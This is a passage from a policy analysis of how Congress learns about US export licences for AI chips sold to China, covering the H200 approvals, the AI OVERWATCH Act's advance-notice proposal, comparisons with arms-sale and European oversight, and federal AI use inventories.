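| Aggregate statistics | Totals for all the applications | Anyone, if Commerce or a committee publishes them |

The report gives an estimated value for the chips a company wants to sell, but need not state how many there are. A billion dollars could buy a large number of older chips or far fewer new ones. The report also need not include the conditions on a licence, the date of the decision or whether the goods shipped. A committee that wants any of these details has to request them under section 1761(h).

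End-use checks are inspections of where an item is going or has gone. BIS carried out 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 54 before granting a licence and 1,786 after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. A worldwide total doesn't show whether anyone visited a particular data centre in China, but the confidential part of the new report should show this, at least for the buyers it covers.

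Commerce must leave out of its annual report anything that could jeopardise an ongoing investigation. This makes sense, since a leak could warn a smuggler, but the exception also removes the cases a committee has most reason to ask about, and the law does not require Commerce to say how many entries it removed. A source told CBS News (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*) that Commerce had "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and other companies, and that the department's leaders cut them down. A spokesman for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the allegations of interference "completely false". The exception would presumably still cover a case that is officially open but that nobody is working on. But it restricts only the annual report, so a chair or ranking member could still request the same records under section 1761(h).

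Commerce had to send the first report by 19 August 2026, but the law does not require it to announce doing so. The law exempts the aggregate statistics from confidentiality but does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders would learn of the report only if Commerce or a committee chose to mention it. The duty is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", which gives Commerce an excuse if money is short. BIS has been late with such reports before. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) noted that the bureau's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 had not appeared, though BIS has since released the one for 2025.

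The larger problem is that the law covers few licences. Mondaq reports that BIS granted only 16 new licences to Entity List companies in the second to fourth quarters of 2025. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds. These figures cover different years and count different things, but the report to Congress clearly concerns a tiny part of BIS's work.

Commerce also decides who is on the two lists, and it has to report only on those listed. It added no companies to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and November 2026, according to a review of the Federal Register in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. In June, Reuters reported that Commerce had held off on adding the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others.

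The Pentagon's Section 1260H list names companies it links to the Chinese military, but being on that list doesn't bring a buyer under Public Law 119-34. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list but appear to be on neither of Commerce's lists. Commerce could therefore comply fully with the law and still leave its largest known approvals of AI chips for China out of its report. If Congress had defined the reporting duty by chip type and country, the report would have included them.

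### The H200 licences

Members of Congress instead requested information about those approvals. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to customers in China, and that the US government would collect a 25% fee. On 22 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the ranking members of the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, used their right under the 2018 act to demand the records by 12 January. They also asked to see each licence within 48 hours of its approval and to be briefed before BIS approved any, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*.

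BIS changed its policy the day after their deadline. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it announced that it would judge applications for the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and comparable chips case by case, instead of presuming denial as it had before. The rule, which BIS (2026) published in the Federal Register on 15 January, applies to chips below limits on both memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, below the limit of 21,000.

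On 25 February, Nvidia disclosed that it had an approval. Commerce gave Warren and Meeks information about that first licence nearly two months after their deadline, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*. Nvidia's investors therefore probably heard about the licence before the two lawmakers could read it. In mid-March, Warren and Meeks said the licence had made them more worried about national security, but the confidentiality rule kept them from giving details, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) noted. The public therefore could not judge whether their concern was justified.

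Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few" H200s had gone to China so far and that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status, The Standard reported. On the same day, Reuters named a unit of the telecoms company ZTE as one of the latest buyers to win approval. Journalists could publish this kind of detail from their own sources, while members of Congress who had it from Commerce could not disclose it.

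The committee published its figures on 19 November, during the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and between December 2025 and 11 May 2026 BIS approved 879,868. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) and *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, list some of the largest buyers.

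| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none |

BIS also approved 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS limited how many chips each seller could ship to each customer, which the total alone would not show. That limit is high, since 75,000 H200s would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days at the 40% utilisation and peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip used in the earlier training example.

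Outsiders can also use the names to check what the companies told BIS. In every application, the companies rated the risk of diversion, meaning that the chips would end up with someone else, as "low". In April, Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to a company called New Century Lettall Data Service. RedState matched the name to a New York Times investigation, which found that the buyer's parent belonged to a group that also has a majority stake in a company that makes parts for Chinese missiles. The Times had also visited the listed offices of two companies that Nvidia had named as installers in its applications, and found both empty. Nvidia says that it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not. Even so, a risk rating that is the same on every application is of little use to BIS, and a committee that saw only totals would not have known that the ratings were all the same.

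A misleading statistic appeared even though the names were published. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes a former US official, Chris McGuire, who found it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips went to companies designated as Chinese military firms. The approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. But the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list only in June 2026, after the count ended. Of the four, only Tencent, with 17% of the chips, was listed when BIS made its decisions. The figures also count chips approved for sale, which may not have been delivered.

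It is unclear who decided to release the records. The committee's announcement used the statute's words, saying that the committee "determines" that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. It also said that the chair, Brian Mast, had "exercised his authorities" under the act, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Neither The Straits Times nor RedState mentions a vote. The members may have voted earlier, or they may have left the decision to Mast. If a chair can make the finding alone, companies have much less protection than the words "full committee" suggest, and the minority has no say. From January, the new Democratic majority could use the same power to publish licences that Republicans would prefer to keep confidential.

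Commerce sometimes publishes buyers' names and order sizes itself. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department announced that it had approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It is therefore hard to argue that such information is always too sensitive to release.

### Approvals and shipments

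The House Foreign Affairs Committee had published licence data twice before. In October 2021 it voted to release figures on two Chinese companies, the telecoms equipment maker Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, at the request of its top Republican, Michael McCaul. In 2023, as chair, McCaul released figures for Chinese companies on the Entity List.

| | 2021 release | 2023 release | 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
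| Buyers | Huawei and SMIC | Chinese companies on the Entity List | Chinese buyers of Nvidia and AMD AI chips |
| Period | November 2020 to April 2021 | January to March 2022 | December 2025 to 11 May 2026 |
| Approved | 301 licences worth almost $103 billion | 192 of 242 applications, worth over $23 billion | 879,868 of 3.4 million chips |
| Time from end of period to release | About six months | About eleven months | About six months |

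Commerce caused only part of the delay. In 2021 the committee had the data in May but didn't publish it until October, according to Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*. In 2026 at least some members had a list of H200 applications by mid-July, four months before the release.

Commerce objected to the 2021 release on several grounds, mainly that a licence is only permission to ship. It said companies used about half of their licences. The H200 figures show an even larger gap between licences and shipments. Hindustan Times notes that the released records mark the approved orders as "not shipped". Kessler testified in July that shipments had barely started. Nvidia later told investors that it had shipped only a fraction of what it was allowed to, and now says it has stopped. Reading 879,868 as the number of chips China had received would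 therefore be wrong by nearly the whole amount.

Approvals are still the right figure for judging what the US government was willing to allow. Shipments also depend on other people's decisions. Lawfare reported that China was restricting imports of the same chips, so the small number of deliveries is weak evidence that the US government was being careful. A committee needs both figures and should be suspicious of an official who answers a question about one with the other.

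BIS also pointed out that licences generally last four years, so a six-month total may include goods that nobody plans to ship until much later. That is a fair complaint about the Huawei and SMIC figures, but a four-year term also makes the low number of H200 shipments less reassuring. If BIS granted the H200 licences for the usual term, companies could still use them in 2030 unless BIS revokes them first. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS had revoked eight Huawei-related licences in the first half of that year. A useful table would therefore show, for each year's approvals, how many chips have shipped, how many the licences still allow, and how many BIS has cancelled.

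Totals also leave out the conditions on a licence. Nvidia described its approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes", and Commerce says that the January rule added significant national security requirements. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of chips whether a condition was strict, or whether anyone checked that the buyer kept to it. The annual report under Public Law 119-34 has to give only the decision on each application, so it does not solve this. BIS could answer its own objection by adding a column for conditions.

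Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported that in 2021 BIS called the data "an arbitrary snapshot in time" that could politicise licensing. The 2026 release had the same weakness, because it stopped at 11 May, missing any later approvals, and a scandal strongly influenced its timing. A report that covered the same licences every year would be much less arbitrary, so BIS's complaint is a good argument for a standing duty to report.

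Approval rates are hard to interpret. BIS approved 79% of the applications in the 2023 release, denied 8% and returned the rest without action, according to Zonebourse's *Les États-Unis ont approuvé 192 licences d'exportation pour des entreprises chinoises*. BIS said that exporters mostly apply when they expect to succeed. If it became stricter, some companies would stop applying, so the approval rate might not fall. BIS approved 26% of the H200 chips that companies requested, but some of the other applications may still have been pending on 11 May, so the remaining 74% were not necessarily refused.

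BIS was also right that licences do not always cover sensitive goods. Of the 113 licences in the 2021 release for sales to Huawei, 80 covered goods that needed a licence only because Huawei was on the Entity List. Of the 188 for SMIC, 121 covered goods that needed one only because SMIC was on the list. A dollar total combines these goods with advanced technology. The numbers in the H200 release are more informative because they cover a single class of chip.

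In July 2024, BIS itself published a summary of its licensing data, with an explanation of the figures, in response to a request from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee also received further data that BIS did not publish, according to Export Compliance Daily. This seems a sensible division, because BIS can explain its figures before its critics do and the committee can check that explanation against the fuller records.

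### Sales that need no licence

Even complete licence records would show where only some AI chips go. American data centres don't need an export licence to buy chips from an American company, so BIS has no licence records of those sales. It has none for many foreign sales either. Until November 2026, sellers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A sale to a French cloud company, for instance, would not normally have required a licence application.

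Chinese companies could also use chips without buying them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for AI chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as the United States tightened its controls on China, and data centres in those countries rented computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. Because the buyer was Malaysian or Singaporean, American records would not have shown that a Chinese company was using the chips.

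Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so BIS will probably start building a record of rented computing power in early 2027.

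The record will have gaps. BIS adds up the chips across several sites only if the sites are linked, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres without triggering a licence requirement. This matters less for training, because separate sites are hard to combine for one run, and 750 H200s at 40% utilisation would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But separate sites work well for answering customers' questions. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, but a company must file a report with BIS to use this exemption.

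The same rule creates a better source of sales figures than the licences themselves. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they file monthly reports and the user or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction. Unlike the report under Public Law 119-34, they record actual sales, chip by chip. They go to BIS, and Congress does not receive them automatically, but a chair or ranking member should be able to request them under section 1761(h) because Commerce obtains them under the export regulations.

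Licence data also misses sales that needed a licence but were made without one. In May 2026, Commerce issued guidance about advanced chips sent without licences to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to Quartz (2026). BIS went further in the preamble to the November rule, stating that its earlier controls had always covered some data centres abroad that mainly served Chinese customers. It told companies that had read the rules more narrowly to report themselves, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. If companies do so, their disclosures could eventually show some of what licence records missed.

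Export licence records do not cover smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, CBS News reported. Even the low end of this wide range is far more than the "very few" H200s that had reached China with a licence by July 2026. A committee that followed only the licences would have spent most of 2026 debating chips that had hardly been shipped to China.

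BIS knows even less about foreign access to AI models. The Biden-era rule on exporting models would have required licences for some models' weights (their trained parameters), but Commerce formally removed it in November 2026. A foreign company that uses an American model over the internet receives neither chips nor weights, so the developer normally has no licence to apply for. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule can apply when a data centre serves a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Even then, the licence is for the data centre's chips, so BIS would not learn from it how much the Chinese company used the model or for what purpose.

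## Telling legislators before a sale is approved

Congress saw the H200 licences only after BIS had granted them. US law requires the president to tell Congress about large arms sales and then wait before approving them. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act to apply the same procedure to AI chips.

### How notice works for arms sales

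Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act covers weapons that the US government sells to foreign governments and weapons that American companies sell under a State Department licence. The company sales are closer to a chip sale. For both, the president must formally notify the Speaker of the House, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before the government signs an offer or issues a licence. This duty applies only to sales at or above a certain value. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives that value and the waiting periods.

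| Buyer | Wait after notice | Major defence equipment | Other defence articles and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and its members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea | 15 days | $25 million | $100 million |
| All others | 30 days | $14 million | $50 million |

These are calendar days, and they keep running during a recess, so the review period for a notice sent as members leave for the summer can end before they return. Congress set the $14 million threshold in 1981, and because of inflation it now covers sales that are much smaller in real terms. A State Department official complained to Mast's committee in March 2026 that outdated thresholds and procedural delays could push buyers toward other suppliers, according to IANS's *US last year cleared $330 billion in arms sales*. Representative Ryan Zinke drafted an amendment in June that would raise the threshold to $30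 million (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Stimson Center, a think tank, has opposed raising the thresholds because Congress would review fewer sales.

Much of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. Since 1976 the executive branch has sent the two committees a confidential preliminary notice. Under a process that began in 2012, it arrives 20 to 40 days before the formal one. Members can ask questions or place a "hold", a request not to proceed. The State Department generally respects a hold if the member has serious concerns, but it can legally go ahead anyway. For sales by companies, the department also forwards licence applications to the committees as soon as it receives them.

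This informal stage lets an administration change a sale without publicly embarrassing the buyer. It also gives a few senior members a good deal of power that is hidden from the public. Mast has complained that a colleague used this power to withhold arms from Israel.

The president can skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency and giving Congress a detailed justification. In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used this power for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. His successor, Antony Blinken, used it for Ukraine and Israel. Marco Rubio used it for Israel in early 2025, and the Arms Control Association (2025) noted that his announcement cited no specific emergency. In March 2026, Rubio used it again for Israel, the Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait.

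Another round of sales followed in early May. The news site Nukta, citing Reuters, put their value at more than $8.6 billion. Representative Meeks's office put it at over $25 billion in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin* (2026), possibly because it counted more sales, and complained that only one case included weapons ready for immediate export. If that is correct, skipping the review did little to speed up most deliveries.

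To block a sale, both houses must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Because the president proposed the sale, opponents normally need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Members have filed 127 of these resolutions since 1974 and only one has become law, according to Roll Call's *Sanders effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). That resolution led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan in 1985. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress has never blocked a sale this way.

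In 1986, Congress nearly blocked a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73–22 and the House 356–62 against the sale, but Reagan vetoed the resolution and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019, President Trump vetoed three resolutions against Pompeo's emergency sales, and the Senate again failed to override. Most attempts fail well before reaching a veto. In April 2026, the Senate rejected two resolutions on arms for Israel by 40–59 and 36–63, according to *Sen. Markey Statement on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2026), published by the senator's office.

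Members have had more success in changing sales than in stopping them. Reagan removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the 1986 package to save the rest. In 1981 he won the Senate's support for selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia by making written commitments, and Congress later required him to certify, before delivery, that they had been met. In 2016, after members objected to subsidising F-16 fighters for Pakistan, the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer lapsed. Administrations have a reason to negotiate because they know members will hear about a sale in time to oppose it.

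### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would require

Mast introduced the bill in December 2025 so that Congress could oversee chip sales "just as it does with arms sales", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). He has since substantially revised the original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025). The version he offered for the House defence bill in June is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

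The June text names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern, and the Secretary of State could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. A company would count as a buyer from one of these countries if it were located or headquartered there or had its ultimate parent there, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule would apply whether or not the buyer was on the Entity List, so the notices would have covered sales to Tencent and Alibaba, which Commerce can leave out of its annual report to Congress.

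The text divides data centre chips into two groups, mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, which includes any with a TPP of 21,000 or more. It could license less powerful chips, generally those with a TPP of at least 4,800, including the H200, after notifying Congress. But for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at a TPP of 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China that was slightly less powerful than an H200.

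At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed licence. The file would show the type and number of chips, the end user and all the conditions. BIS would also have to certify four things:

- The sale has enforceable safeguards to ensure that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly.
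- The sale will not harm the US defence industrial base or the supply of chips to American buyers.
- It will not harm the US lead in total computing power.
- It will not harm national security.

BIS would have to attach the analysis behind each certification and an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI. The Director of National Intelligence could add an alternative assessment. Members would see more than the number of chips and the buyer's name, and might learn that the intelligence agencies disagreed with Commerce.

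The first certification could restrict sales more than the waiting period does, because an official probably could not honestly certify that a company the size of Tencent will never support Chinese surveillance, even indirectly. An administration that took the requirement literally would approve almost no sales. One determined to sell would probably sign anyway, but a committee could later compare its certification with what the buyer did.

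The wait would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, which would account for the summer recess. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because the clause on joint resolutions still gives Congress only 30 days to enact one. After those 30 days, Congress could still stop the sale by passing an ordinary law.

Mast's original bill also copied the special voting rules for arms sales. Those rules give the responsible Senate committee ten days to report a resolution, after which a senator can move to take it from the committee, and they limit debate on the resolution to ten hours. This lets a senator force a vote that the leadership would prefer to avoid. The June text drops these rules, so the leaders of either house could let the 30 days pass without a vote. It also limits the licensing information in a resolution to the chips, the quantity and the end user, which would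 let members debate a sale without publishing the rest of the file.

Unlike the arms law, the bill has no emergency waiver and no minimum value, so a sale of ten covered chips would require the same paperwork as a sale of 75,000. The June text would also cancel existing licences and make BIS refuse new ones until two weeks after Commerce sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could prolong the ban by not finishing it.

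The June text might leave the government knowing less about some chip exports. American companies that met certain security standards could install covered chips in their own data centres abroad without a licence, except in embargoed countries. BIS would then lose some licence records that it could otherwise have shared with Congress.

### The objections and the defence bill

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post arguing that it would limit Trump's ability to position the United States against China. The activist Laura Loomer warned that if Democrats won the House, Hakeem Jeffries could approve chip sales to China or delay Trump's restrictions. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026)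 reported that Mast replied that this "isn't a serious argument" and called it Nvidia's lobbying line.

Loomer was wrong about the first danger, because a joint resolution could only forbid a licence that BIS already wanted to grant. A more reasonable worry is that members would object to a sale because its buyer or seller was in the news. The president's veto makes it difficult for Congress to block a sale for that reason, but a single member can place a confidential hold. If BIS began to respect holds as the State Department does, politics could affect chip licences without a vote.

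Representative Darrell Issa, who voted "present", objected to the delay. He told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator" and suggested moving Congress's review to the start of the application process so that the review would not hold up production. This seems practical, since the State Department already forwards arms licence applications when they arrive. But BIS would not have written the conditions by then, and members would spend time on applications that BIS later refused. Members could read the application early and still get a shorter notice once BIS had drafted the licence.

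The commercial objection is that customers will buy from other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

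The satellite law affected customers around the world, which makes it a useful warning about broad controls. The notice requirement would affect sales to only a few countries, mainly China, which was already restricting imports of the H200. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Eastland reports, so the immediate cost would be small, though the company would lose some of its chance to return to that market. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. That earlier measure would have given American buyers priority for AI chips.

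Mast's main reply is that these chips have military uses, so Congress should treat them like weapons. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, preferred an outright ban on H200 sales but supported the bill because it would delay sales and let Congress review them. Mast has also criticized the arms sales process itself. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Reforming America’s Defense Sales* (2026), he calls it "a cold war relic" and defends an emergency sale to Israel. He can fairly distinguish between delaying an ally's weapons and delaying a rival's chips. But if members support a waiting period only when they dislike the buyer, a future majority that favoured chip sales to China might add a waiver.

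The White House gave technical advice on the committee's version of the bill and later added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, but it had not endorsed the bill by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

By then, supporters were trying to attach the bill to the fiscal 2027 NDAA, the yearly defence policy law. The House-passed version had no comparable chip provisions. The Korea Times reported that the Senate version already included the bill, but on 23 November Kasanmascheff described the Senate's chip provisions as a proposed amendment. The accounts may differ because the Senate was moving slowly. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed NDAA with a text from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

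On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include the bill in the final NDAA. Eastland reported that the bill had changed very little and that leaders could release the full package within days. Both houses still have to pass the package, and Trump has to sign it.

It is not yet clear whether the final text will include the 30-day notice. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but BIS can change its technical limits after 18 months. The June text worked this way, with a period of 24 months after the strategy. Whether the final law also bans the H200 matters more for Congress's role, because such a ban would leave members few important licences to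 review.

### How three European parliaments do it

In the United Kingdom, ministers decide on export licences and Parliament learns about them afterwards. The Export Control Act 2002 requires an annual report, and the government also publishes quarterly statistics on the licences it has granted and refused. The statistics show the destination, type of goods and usually the value, but not the names of the exporter and buyer. They cover weapons and civilian goods with military uses, so they could include advanced chips. The figures are weakest for open licences, which have no fixed value and let a company make repeated shipments.

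The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee can question ministers about the figures. It took over this work in 2024 from four select committees that had done it jointly. An earlier joint committee asked to see sensitive applications before ministers decided on them, and the government refused. British MPs therefore get good, regular figures, but they usually have to learn about a controversial buyer from the press or a court case.

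Germany tells its parliament sooner, though still after the decision. Under a practice that began in 2014, the government informs the Bundestag of final approvals of the most sensitive arms exports, normally within two weeks. In October 2014, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that members who ask about an approved export are entitled to know the type and number of weapons, the country, the companies involved and the total value. The government can keep its reasons confidential and need not discuss pending applications. Members can protest soon after an approval, but they have no formal way to stop the export.

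Sweden consults parliamentarians before it decides on some exports. Its Export Control Council consists of current or former members of parliament from the parties in the Riksdag. The head of the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, the licensing agency, chairs the council and chooses which important or unusual cases to bring to it. The members discuss these cases in confidence and advise the agency, but the agency makes the decision or refers the case to the government. The full Riksdag gets an annual report.

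| System | Who receives the information | When | What they see | Power to stop a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US arms sales | The Speaker and two committees | 15 or 30 days before the final step | Each large sale | Joint resolution, subject to veto |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, June text | Two committees | 30 or 60 days before approval | Each licence for a covered chip, with conditions and analysis | Joint resolution, with no guaranteed vote |
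| United Kingdom | Parliament and the public | Quarterly and yearly, after decisions | Licences by country and type of goods | None |
| Germany | The Bundestag | About two weeks after approval | The most sensitive arms exports | None |
| Sweden | A cross-party council | Before the decision | Cases the agency selects | Advice only |

The Swedish council brings in every party without a public fight, but the agency controls the agenda, so members may never hear about a case it considers routine. The American bill would avoid this by requiring notice of every covered licence. Without the special voting rules, however, the bill would work rather like the Swedish system in practice, because members could object but would usually depend on officials to listen.

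### Whether the arms sales model suits chips

Advance notice would have mattered for the H200 licences. Under the bill, the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have received the full file a month before approval. Their staff could have checked who owned the buyer, visited the installer's address or asked why every application listed the risk of diversion as low. An annual report could prompt the same checks, but perhaps a year after the chips had shipped.

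The timing matters more for chips than for most weapons. Fighter aircraft often take years to build, and Congress can pass a law blocking a sale at any point before delivery. A chipmaker with stock in a warehouse can ship within weeks of getting a licence, so the 30 days may be the only realistic chance to object. H200 shipments were unusually slow, and Congress cannot count on future shipments taking as long.

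Members learn less about how a buyer will use its purchase from notice of a chip sale than from notice of a weapons sale. A country that buys fighters normally keeps them in its own air force, but a cloud company can use chips for shopping recommendations and rent the same chips to a military contractor later that day. The bill's certification about the buyer's future conduct is meant to address this, but only later inspections can show whether it was right.

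Notices about sales to China would probably be few enough to manage. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times investigation that found Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Two committees could properly read files on two dozen companies, but not on the tens of thousands of applications of all kinds that BIS handles in a year, or on every routine sale to a data centre in Malaysia. Periodic totals would suit those sales better, with separate notices only for unusually large ones or for buyers with Chinese parent companies.

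A minimum size would also keep trivial sales from reaching the committees. The arms law shows the trouble with setting this threshold in dollars, and chip prices can change quickly. A threshold based on computing power would be more stable, though Congress would have to raise it as chips improved. BIS already uses one in its November rule on overseas data centres. The threshold should apply to the total a buyer's corporate group orders over a year, because otherwise a seller could avoid it by splitting one large order into many small ones.

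Even a complete set of notices would show only what BIS intended to approve, so a committee would still need regular reports on shipments. If each notice had a reference number that BIS repeated in those reports, members could follow a sale from application to delivery.

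## Government use of AI: what is reported and what is left out

The US government buys AI, and its civilian agencies publish a yearly list of what they use it for. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not, although legislators have the most reason to ask about their uses. To learn about those uses, Congress depends on a few narrow reporting duties, its own auditors and the press.

### The civilian inventory

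In December 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what agencies must report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a "use case" as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its work.

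Agencies list AI uses that are in development, on trial or in operation, and keep retired uses on the list for one more year. For each use, they state the problem it is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the vendor, whether it involves personal information and whether it is "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For high-impact uses in operation, agencies also report whether they tested the system beforehand, assessed its impact, arranged an independent review and set up an appeals process. The form has no field for what the system cost, how many people use it or what has gone wrong with it.

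OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of AI collectively, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing code. An agency confirms once that it uses AI for these purposes and does not describe each instance. This is reasonable, since few people would read thousands of entries about routine uses. But "writing code" could mean writing a small script or rewriting the software that calculates benefits, and the agency has to describe the rewrite separately only if it decides that the use is high-impact.

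An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more safeguards for a high-impact use if following them would increase risk overall or seriously impede the agency's work. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the reason. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each. The Pentagon does not have to submit an inventory, but OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies from reporting waivers.

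Each agency sends its list of AI uses to OMB and posts it, with some entries removed, on its website. Agencies can withhold what freedom of information law would let them withhold, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation. The guidance does not provide for a separate copy for Congress, so legislators normally see the same spreadsheet as the public. A committee that wanted the withheld entries could ask OMB for them.

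The larger omission is national security. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies submit no inventory under this guidance, and civilian departments leave out any AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes classified systems and those used for intelligence or military command. Agencies also leave out basic and applied research, unless the research is meant to build a particular tool for their own use or they already use the resulting AI to influence decisions about people.

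### Why the totals are hard to read

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, from 1,757 the year before, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%, which implies a starting figure of about 2,100. A member of Congress could quote either rate in good faith. The most likely explanation for the difference is that agencies added entries to the 2024 inventory after OMB first published it, and the two outlets compared 2025 with different versions.

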